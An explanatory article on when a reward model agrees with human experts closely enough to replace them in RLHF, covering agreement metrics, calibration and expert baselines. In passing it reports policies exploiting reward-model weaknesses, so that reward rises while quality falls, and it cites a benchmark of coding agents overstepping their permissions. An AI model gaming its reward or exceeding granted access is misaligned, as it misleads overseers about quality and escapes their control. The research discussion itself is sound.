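# Deciding when a reward model agrees with human experts well enough to replace them in preference-based fine-tuning

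## How a reward model takes over from human judges

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but people can tell which of two answers is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a limited number of answers, and developers build an automated scorer, called a reward model, that imitates those comparisons. The reward model then rates the much larger number of answers that the language model writes during training.

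The handover happens when the reward model's verdicts replace expert verdicts in training. A developer who hands over too early fine-tunes the language model on a bad imitation of expert judgement, while waiting too long means paying experts for verdicts that the reward model would have given anyway. How closely the reward model must agree with the experts before the handover depends on how the pipeline works.

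### One prompt from start to finish

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) includes a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries, each from a different culture and period, with a short account of its history and puzzling origins. A request like this has no answer key. The model being trained, called the policy, has usually already learned to answer questions by imitating answers that people wrote. It generates words partly at random, so it can write several different answers to the curator.

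Experts then compare those answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT project gave the pipeline its standard form. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one, so a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together. The labels are also relative. As Lambert points out, both answers in a pair can be wrong and the preferred one merely less so.

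The developers fit a scorer to these pairs, and training can then continue without the experts. The policy writes new answers to the curator and to thousands of prompts that no expert has labelled. The scorer scores each answer, and the training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, an answer's score counts only relative to those of the other answers to the same prompt. If eight answers average 0.6, the algorithm makes an answer that scored 0.8 more likely and one that scored 0.5 less likely. The adjusted policy then writes the next batch of answers, and the process repeats.

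### Turning preferences into numbers

An expert says "A is better than B", while the training algorithm needs a number for A alone. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of A winning depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

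Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 in A's favor predicts that A wins 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these predictions, so a score of 4.2 is informative only when compared with another score.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. For each pair, the training loss is

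loss = −log P(the answer the expert chose beats the other one)

Suppose the reward model scores answer A to the curator one point above answer B, which means it gives the expert a 0.73 probability of choosing A. If the expert did choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the expert chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss. Each comparison pushes on the score gap in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the expert rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so confident mistakes change the model most.

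The formula gives each answer a single strength, so it can't represent disagreement between judges. If half the experts strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the model learns a gap near zero between the two answers' strengths, as it would if every expert thought them equally good.

### Three kinds of scorer

The classic reward model, described above, learns from preference labels to output a single number. A newer kind, the generative reward model, writes out its reasoning first. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a small open model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes one that reads two answers, discusses their strengths, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. Training penalises the distance between its numbers and the labelled ones. If the labels were scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, and the model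 outputs scores of 3 and 2 and a ranking of 3, it loses two points. During policy training, the reward model compares each answer with two others, and the answer's reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores, with the ranking as a tie-breaker.

Researchers have not settled whether generative or single-number reward models imitate people better. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites work finding that generative models handle unfamiliar answers better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that single-number models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative models improved much more when scaled up to 32 billion.

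An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers, without training it on preference labels for that task. Its verdict can serve directly as the reward. *Nemotron 3 Nano* used a judge this way on about 3,000 tasks, to check whether the policy had followed subtle instructions over several turns of conversation. A judge can also replace the human labellers whose preferences would otherwise train a reward model. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had an existing model compare each pair of answers four times, with the order randomised. It averaged the four verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and trained a reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs. When developers use a judge, they may build the scorer without any expert labels, and a comparison with experts is then the only evidence that it applies the same standards.

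A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge checks. Lambert gives ten for the curator's prompt. Five are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, a different culture and period for each), and five are softer principles, such as leaving out needless detail. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual calculation, in which a judge returns yes or no on each criterion and the reward is the weighted sum of the verdicts, rescaled. If each hard rule were worth two points and each principle one, an answer that repeated a culture and included needless detail would earn 12 of 15 points, a reward of 0.8. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) takes a similar weighted average for long research reports but allows partial credit on each criterion.

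Rubrics let experts write criteria instead of judging each answer. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a policy on 1,204 health prompts with automatically generated rubrics, then tested it on 500 more with rubrics written by experts. A language model applied the rubrics, so no expert had to read an answer. But the same model was used in training and in the test, so anything it consistently misread could inflate both the training and test scores.

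Developers also combine the three. In the chat training described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used a generative reward model, compared every answer with a fixed answer from another company's model, and averaged the scores on separate rubrics to get the reward. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable or rubric-graded rewards is now a standard stage of training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

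### More answers than experts can read

At each training step, *Nemotron 3 Nano* took 128 prompts and had the policy write 16 answers to each. Comparing every pair of answers would take 120 comparisons per prompt. The team instead arranged the answers in a ring and compared only neighbours, which took 16 comparisons per prompt, or 2,048 per step. If an expert needed five minutes for each comparison, one step would still take about 170 hours. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), another NVIDIA project, learned from 82,000 preference pairs in total, some of them synthetic, which is about as many comparisons as the ring requires in 40 steps.

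Even in the much smaller InstructGPT run, which had human rankings for 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy on 256,000 unlabeled answers to about 31,000 prompts.

Human preference data is expensive. Lambert puts a fairly small contract at around $500,000. In *Autorubric* (2026), a language model graded 50 training steps against expert-curated criteria for about $12, though on only a few hundred prompts. Timing is a harder constraint than cost. The answers at step 200 come from a policy that did not exist at step 199, so nobody can label them in advance, and the algorithm needs their scores before it can continue. Human labels arrive in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, by Lambert's account, and teams often throw out much of the early material.

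In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe a division of data in which labelled examples train the reward model and unlabelled ones train the policy. They count being able to evaluate the reward model in isolation as a further benefit. Developers can therefore test the reward model before it replaces human judges, but the test takes place outside the training run in which the reward model will be used.

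### Three decisions that go by the name of stopping

A team that talks about when to stop may have any of three decisions in mind.

One way to hand over judging is to stop collecting human labels and freeze the reward model. The method does not require this. Ouyang and colleagues note that collection and training can alternate indefinitely, with each new policy supplying answers for the next reward model, although most of their own comparisons came from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. A freeze can also be temporary. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA built a reward model that follows written principles, so that the team could fix weaknesses between training rounds by changing the principles and adding targeted data, without retraining the reward model. Four months later, for Nemotron 3.5 Super, the company trained a new variant of it and added newly collected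 preference data.

A developer can also end expert review for one class of items and keep it for the rest. For example, the reward model might judge tone and formatting while doctors keep comparing answers about drug doses. Lambert cites research in which the best results came from sending a set of difficult items to people and most of the others to AI.

The last is to stop training the policy. In a small example from *Autorubric*, the average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third and then fell. *Autorubric* reports the policy from step 25 of 50, which had scored best on 81 held-out prompts, and this choice did not change any expert's workload.

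How much agreement with experts is enough depends on the labels and the reviews, but also on the length of the run. A longer run moves the policy further from the answers that experts compared, so a scorer that is safe for 50 steps may not be safe for 500. Ouyang and colleagues limited this drift with a penalty that grows as the policy's word choices depart from those of the model it started as. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* and the study of expert-built tasks both trained without an effective penalty of this kind, so they relied more on the scorer.

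### The assumption behind a handover

When developers replace expert judges with a reward model, they infer from its agreement with experts on a sample of answers that they can trust it on the answers training will produce. Let a(π) be the share of answer pairs on which the reward model and the experts agree when policy π wrote the answers. A test before training estimates a(π₀), where π₀ is the policy, or mixture of other models, that supplied the test answers. But the training run depends on a(π₁), a(π₂) and so on, for policies that do not exist yet. A larger test estimates a(π₀) more precisely but adds no information about agreement under these later policies.

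InstructGPT is some evidence that the inference can hold. A single reward model, fitted mostly to answers from before reinforcement learning, scored policies of three very different sizes, and labellers then preferred the largest policy's answers to those of untuned GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. But untuned GPT-3 is a weak baseline, and a policy can improve a great deal even when the reward model scoring it is often wrong.

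However, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in their reward models. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while quality as experts judge it falls. Two scorers with the same agreement rate can also train quite different models if they make different kinds of error. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of updates, whereas a consistent error pushes the policy the same way every time. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are consistent and more biased.

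### Who counts as an expert

In this literature, "expert" can mean any of at least three groups, and a reward model that could replace one of them might be useless for replacing another.

Crowd judges are ordinary users or casual workers who pick the answer they like. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* was trained partly on data from a public website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models. A reward model that agrees with crowd judges predicts popular taste, which may be all a developer wants for a general chatbot.

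Trained labellers apply the researchers' standard rather than their own. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chose them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on test comparisons, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 17 had a bachelor's or master's degree, but the contractors compared answers on whatever customers had asked about, whether or not they knew the subject. Their instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A reward model that agreed perfectly with the training labels would therefore have disagreed with the same people's final evaluations wherever those aims conflict.

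Domain professionals, such as doctors, lawyers or engineers, can see errors that a careful layperson would miss. An archaeologist reading the answers to the museum curator might notice that one of the five artefacts never existed, while a crowd judge enjoys the prose and a trained labeller checks that the answer covers five cultures and five periods. A reward model that replaces the archaeologist must therefore reproduce knowledge as well as taste. Domain professionals are also the scarcest and most expensive judges, so the pressure to replace them is greatest where there are the fewest labels to test the reward model against.

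## Ways of scoring agreement between a reward model and experts

To compare a reward model with experts, a developer has both judge the same answers and counts how often their verdicts match. The same reward model can score 85% on one measure of agreement and 0.48 on another. The right measure depends on whether the verdicts are choices between two answers, yes-or-no decisions on rubric criteria, or scores on a scale.

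### Pairwise accuracy and ties

The usual measure for preference pairs is pairwise accuracy:

pairwise accuracy = pairs on which the scorer picks the expert's choice / all pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer experts preferred. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so putting the preferred answer ahead by 0.01 counts as much as putting it ahead by 5. It also ignores stakes, so a wrong verdict about a drug dose lowers accuracy as much as a wrong verdict about phrasing.

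The formula leaves open what happens when the scorer gives both answers the same score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts equal scores as wrong. This rarely matters for a reward model whose scores have many decimal places, but LLM judges tend to give round numbers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade answers from 0 to 100, and the judge used only about 20 different values. In a set of 7,000 pairs, 60% were ties. Where there was no tie, the judge picked the better answer 75% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers the figure to 60.5%, and counting ties as wrong would lower it to about 30%. When Landesberg asked the same judge to compare the two answers directly, ties fell to 4% and accuracy, with ties as half right, rose to 81%. The judge could tell many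 of the tied answers apart, but its coarse scores hid this. (The reference labels here were stored scores, not fresh expert verdicts.)

Experts produce ties too. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, looked at translations that professional translators had scored by counting errors, and up to 53% of pairs had equal scores. They proposed giving credit for a correct tie:

accuracy with ties = (pairs both judges rank the same way + pairs both judges tie) / all pairs

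In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, experts give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which matches the experts on 14 of the 15 possible pairs, or 93%. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It correctly orders every pair that the experts scored differently, but it also gives different scores to the four translations they rated equal, so it matches on only 9 of 15 pairs, or 60%. A developer who dropped the experts' ties would score the second scorer at 100%, yet using it in training would reward the policy for differences that experts consider meaningless. Since a scorer with fine-grained scores almost never produces an exact tie, Deutsch and colleagues also treat small gaps between its scores as ties before they compare scorers.

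Some benchmarks use more than two answers per question. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model must usually pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A reward model that scored the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pick the correct answer 73% of the time (0.9 cubed), so the same model can get 90% on pairs and 73% on sets of four. A separate part of the benchmark has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether that gap is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

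### One table of rubric verdicts

Suppose an expert and a scorer each decide whether answers meet 200 rubric criteria:

| | Scorer: met | Scorer: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Expert: unmet | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The reward model and the experts agree on 170 of 200 verdicts, so raw agreement is 85%. But a scorer that marked every criterion as met would reach 80%.

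Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each assigned "met" at random but at their usual rate. They would both mark "met" on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of criteria and "unmet" on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, for a total of 71%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.48, so the scorer achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The scorer that always marks "met" gets a kappa of 0.

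Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The judges disagree on 15% of verdicts. Of all 400 labels, 330 are "met" and 70 "unmet", so two labels drawn at random differ 28.9% of the time. This is the expected disagreement, and alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.289, again 0.48. Alpha adds little to kappa when there are two judges and yes-or-no labels, but it also works with more than two judges, with missing labels and with ordered scales. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a developer can measure disagreement by the squared distance between scores, so that 4 against 5 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses alpha because in many datasets different people label different items.

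Macro-F1 scores each label separately and averages the results:

F1 for "met" = 2 × both met / (2 × both met + disagreements) = 300/330 = 0.91

F1 for "unmet" = 2 × both unmet / (2 × both unmet + disagreements) = 40/70 = 0.57

macro-F1 = (0.91 + 0.57) / 2 = 0.74

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro-F1 for rubric verdicts, which is less sensitive to label imbalance than raw agreement.

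The figures differ so much because the scorer agreed with the expert on 150 of the 160 met criteria but only 20 of the 40 unmet ones. Raw agreement counts every verdict equally, so the met criteria carry four times the weight of the unmet ones. Macro-F1 weights the two labels equally. Kappa subtracts the 71 percentage points of agreement expected by chance from the label frequencies, and the scorer achieved 14 of the remaining 29. The scales also differ, since always answering "met" gives 0 on kappa but 0.44 on macro-F1.

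### When one label is rare

All of these figures depend on how common each label is. If the scorer keeps the same error rates but the expert now marks 190 of the 200 criteria as met, raw agreement rises to 92%, while kappa falls to 0.33 and macro-F1 to 0.66.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the shares the scorer gets right for each label. In the table these are 94% for "met" and 50% for "unmet", so balanced accuracy is 72%, however common failures are. The same two shares determine how well the scorer tracks progress. The scorer passes 94% of the criteria the expert would pass and 50% of those the expert would fail, a difference of 44 points. If the policy's true pass rate rose by 10 points, the scorer's measured pass rate would therefore rise by only 4.4 points.

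The choice of measure can change which judge ranks higher. In one case from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 answers violated safety rules. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other answers, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B scores higher on raw agreement (90% to 85%) and macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68), but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because it is better at showing which of two models breaks the rules more often. A developer who worries more about false alarms could reasonably choose Judge B.

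Very rare labels can make kappa almost meaningless. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their permissions, one judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on improper file reading but −0.01 on damage to the computing environment. Such damage was so rare that chance agreement was close to 100%, so a few disagreements pushed kappa below zero even though the judge and the humans nearly always agreed. Conversely, two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, agreed on only 75.6% of rubric verdicts but had a kappa of 0.51, higher than in the table above, because chance agreement was only about 50%. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha. Reporting the four counts, as in the table, is better still, because readers can calculate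 the other measures from them.

The counts also show the direction of the errors, which kappa and macro-F1 don't show. One judge that Zheng and colleagues tested marked 37% of criteria as met, whereas two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54% as met.

Kappa adds no information beyond accuracy for preference pairs if every pair has a winner and the order is random, because chance agreement is then 50% and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges and found a much larger gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, a set of expert comparisons that allows ties. Raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at one third, but 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts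 called ties, which probably explains most of the gap.

### Correlation

When experts and scorer both give scores on a scale, developers often report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line. Spearman's applies the same calculation to ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, counts pairs:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

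Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. All three correlations run from −1 to 1. Pearson's is vulnerable to outliers. Deutsch and colleagues added one extreme point to a noisy set of scores, and Pearson's correlation rose to 0.99 while Kendall's was 0.82.

Correlation measures how closely a reward model's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores, but ignores whether they are higher or lower overall. A model that rates every answer two points higher than the experts do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. This offset is harmless in GRPO, which uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, but it matters if the developer accepts all answers above a fixed score. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations with experts from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69, and warns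 against treating them as agreement rates.

A correlation over all answers to all prompts can also be high when the scorer ranks answers to the same prompt badly. Here an expert and a scorer each rate three answers to three prompts:

| Prompt | Expert's scores | Scorer's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8, 9, 10 | 10, 9, 8 |
| Medium | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Hard | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |

Over all nine answers, the scorer's Pearson and Spearman correlations with the expert are both 0.8, even though it ranks each prompt's answers in reverse order. It has learned which prompts tend to get good answers, which is useless in GRPO. Training on its scores would push the policy towards the answer the expert liked least for each prompt.

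Landesberg found a milder version of this effect on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The pooled correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The judge chose the best of the four answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

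The remedy is to calculate the correlation separately for each prompt and average the results:

per-prompt correlation = average over prompts of the correlation between the scorer's and the expert's scores for that prompt's answers

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) derives this measure, the correlation between the reward model's advantages and the expert's, from the way training works. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score for that prompt, so any tendency to score all answers to a prompt high or low cancels out. If a small training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to the reward model's advantage, the expert's average score changes roughly in proportion to the average product of the two advantages. Dividing that average by the spread of both sets of scores gives the correlation. Ye and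 Benton used a stronger language model in place of a human expert and needed about 1,000 graded answers to measure the correlation cleanly. In one experiment, they took 16 answers to each of 50 prompts.

Dividing by the spread makes a prompt whose answers barely differ count as much as one whose answers differ greatly. If either judge gives every answer to a prompt the same score, the correlation is undefined, and software usually drops the prompt. Deutsch and colleagues showed that dropping prompts can inflate a scorer's average correlation. When they rounded one scorer's output to a few levels, hard items became ties and dropped out, and the average correlation rose sharply. A developer who reports a per-prompt correlation should also say how many prompts it leaves out.

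### Calibration

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of about 1.4 means that the reward model gives the higher-scoring answer an 80% chance of winning. The reward model is well calibrated if experts choose that answer in 80% of such pairs. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The developer sorts pairs into groups by predicted probability and calculates

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of pairs in the group) × |share the scorer got right − average confidence|

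For example, suppose a reward model is 60% confident on 100 pairs and gets 58 right, and 90% confident on another 100 and gets 75 right. It is overconfident by only 2 percentage points on the first set but by 15 on the second, so its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points.

Accuracy and calibration are separate properties. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but raises 80% confidence to 94%. A model that gives every answer the same score has 50% confidence in every comparison and, if it breaks ties at random, almost no calibration error. In practice, accuracy and calibration often improve together. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), three models had accuracies of 70%, 81% and 91% on RewardBench, with calibration errors of 27%, 11% and 5%. However, those errors were measured by comparing predictions of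 whether an answer was bad, normal or good with labels that GPT-4o and humans had checked.

Poor calibration is often easy to fix. *WildReward* (2026) describes fitting two numbers, a multiplier and an offset, that convert score gaps into probabilities. When these were fitted on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half, the calibration error was below 3%. LLM judges that compare answers directly produce no score gap, so their confidence has to be measured another way. Landesberg found that asking a judge to state the probability that answer A was better gave an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the probabilities the model assigned to its output words.

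Calibration matters most when a developer uses the confidence itself, for instance to send uncertain pairs to experts.

### Choices that change the score

A developer can raise or lower any of these scores without changing the scorer, simply by choosing different labels or test answers.

A scorer usually looks better when compared with the experts' majority vote than with their individual labels. Suppose that in every pair 70% of experts prefer one answer, and the scorer always picks it. The scorer agrees with a single random expert 70% of the time, with the majority of three experts 78% of the time, and with the majority of a very large panel almost always. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the majority vote of three senior physicians. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object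 that a majority label discards what individual experts thought. They set aside one expert at a time and compare the scorer's label with each of the others' labels. Omar and colleagues point out that individual humans also disagree with the majority, so a scorer's agreement with it is hard to interpret without knowing how often individual experts agree with it.

The mix of easy and close pairs can matter even more. When Landesberg's judge compared answers directly, it was right on 66% of pairs with a small quality gap and 94% of those with a large one. At those rates, it would score 89% on a test with 80% easy pairs and 20% close ones, and 72% with the opposite mix. Malik and colleagues found that reward models scored about 20 points lower on their benchmark than on its easier predecessor, though part of the drop comes from choosing among four answers instead of two. Subject matter has a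 similar effect. The top model they tested scored 98% at spotting off-topic answers but 66% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions.

Answer order affects LLM judges that see both answers at once, but not reward models that score each answer separately. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 to 19 percentage points. The judge with the largest gap was also the most consistent when shown the same pair again in the same order, so repeating a test in the same order does not reveal this bias. If the expert's choice always comes first, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 100% agreement. Developers should randomise the order, or use both orders and check whether the verdict changes.

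Length is harder to separate from quality, because a longer answer may be better. If experts chose the longer answer in 70% of test pairs, a scorer that always chose the longer answer would agree with them 70% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length differences and verdicts for any of their 21 judges, though they used only one set of judging instructions. Pooling results can hide an effect of length, just as it can hide bad rankings. In *ClinConsensus*, the correlation between an answer's length and its rubric-based score was 0.06 overall but 0.21 after controlling for the model and the case. A simple check is to calculate accuracy separately for pairs where the expert chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one.

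Finally, the test answers may not come from the current policy. Malik and colleagues drew theirs from 20 models. Answers from the current policy often resemble one another more closely, so pairs of them may be harder to rank. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a mismatch between test and training prompts can also mislead, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the training prompts predicted training results much better than accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. A developer who can afford only a few hundred expert labels should therefore collect them on fresh answers that the current policy gives to the training prompts.

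### Which measure to use

| Use | Measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers | Pairwise accuracy | How ties count, and results for close pairs |
| Checking rubric criteria | Macro-F1 or balanced accuracy | All four counts |
| Comparing two judges who give labels | Cohen's kappa | Raw agreement and label frequencies |
| Comparing several experts, with missing labels or ordered scores | Krippendorff's alpha | Number of labels per item |
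| Ranking items across a whole test set | Spearman's or Kendall's correlation | Average difference in scores |
| Rewarding answers to the same prompt in training | Per-prompt correlation | Number of prompts left out |
| Treating score gaps as confidence | Calibration error | Pairwise accuracy |

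## How far experts agree with one another, and how close automated scorers come

Whether a reward model agrees with experts well enough to replace them depends on the expert baseline, which is how often qualified people agree with each other on the same items. A model might pick the doctor's preferred answer in 72% of pairs. If doctors agree with one another on 95% of those pairs, the model makes many mistakes that a doctor would not. If they agree on 70%, it matches a doctor about as well as another doctor would.

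When two experts choose different answers, a scorer can agree with only one of them, so disagreement among experts keeps even a flawless scorer below 100% agreement.

### What the baseline implies

A simple model links the two agreement rates. Assume that every pair has one better answer, that each expert picks it with probability p and the scorer with probability q, and that all of them make their mistakes independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

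expert–expert agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

scorer–expert agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If each expert is right on 85% of pairs (p = 0.85) and their errors are independent, two experts agree 74.5% of the time. They are both right on 72.25% of pairs and both wrong on 2.25%. A perfect scorer agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, which is 85% of the time. A scorer that is right on 70% of pairs (q = 0.70) agrees with an expert 64% of the time, only 21 points less than the perfect scorer.

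A developer can observe the agreement rates but not p or q. Rearranging the formulas recovers them:

2p − 1 = √(2 × expert–expert agreement − 1)

2q − 1 = (2 × scorer–expert agreement − 1) / (2p − 1)

Here is what the formulas imply about a scorer that agrees with experts on 72% of pairs, under three different baselines:

| Experts agree with each other | Accuracy of each expert | Agreement of a perfect scorer with an expert | Accuracy of the 72% scorer |
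|---|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 95% | 95% | 74% |
| 74.5% | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| 62.5% | 75% | 75% | 94% |

The scorer in the last row agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other. This is possible because a judge who is right more often than the experts will match any one of them more often than a second expert does.

### Mistakes that experts share

The model gives wrong estimates when experts and scorer make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 10% of pairs every expert prefers the worse answer because it sounds more confident. On the remaining pairs the experts err independently, and each is still right on 85% of all pairs. They would agree on 91% of pairs, and a developer using the formulas would estimate their accuracy at 95%.

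A perfect scorer would agree with these experts 85% of the time and would look worse than another expert. A scorer that is misled by confident writing in the same cases as the experts, but is otherwise perfect, would agree with them 95% of the time, so the comparison would rank it above the perfect scorer. A reward model fitted to the experts' labels is likely to resemble the second scorer, because its training rewards it for reproducing whatever the experts do consistently, including their mistakes.

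Differences in difficulty between pairs cause a smaller error. If half the pairs are obvious and experts are right 70% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is 85%. They agree on 79% of pairs, rather than the 74.5% expected if they were 85% accurate on every pair, so the formulas would overestimate their accuracy at 88%.

Experts sometimes disagree without either being mistaken. Two lawyers may read the same pair of memos correctly and prefer different ones because one cares more about brevity. In such cases, p measures how often an expert sides with the prevailing view. The formulas still help in judging whether a gap between two agreement rates is large or small, but only evidence from outside the panel can establish that the experts are right.

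### TASTE, a field where experts barely agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured an expert baseline in AI safety research, where no answer key exists and even experienced people disagree. It tested whether language models could predict which of two research proposals a researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as why a model's defences score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety from a fellowship programme and an independent research centre. For each question, four researchers read the three proposals, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six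 minutes per proposal for solo reading and four for discussion.

The two pairs never discussed a question with each other, so the researchers in one pair could serve as a check on the other. Agreement between them, on proposals written for the same question, was as follows:

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
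| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but the second figure counts only confident judgements made after discussion. Across all judgements, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Counting only the confident judgements made before discussion gives 59%. The further rise to 68% could be due to chance, because it rests on only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

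Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. More time or better writing could fix most of these. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In those cases neither researcher had made an obvious error, so the benchmark could not show that a scorer was wrong because it agreed with one and not the other.

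To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. For proposals answering the same question, the two-point rule raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left fewer than 20 comparisons. Baig and colleagues therefore added pairs of proposals written for different questions, where the same rule raised agreement from 64% to 79%. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 candidate pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

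The "correct" answer to each pair is the opinion of that one confident researcher, and the estimated expert accuracy of 77% is the rate at which other researchers agree with it. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal at random from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, then checked which proposal had the higher score, leaving out ties. Baig and colleagues also give a more conventional figure, from pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. It is 83%, six points higher, but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

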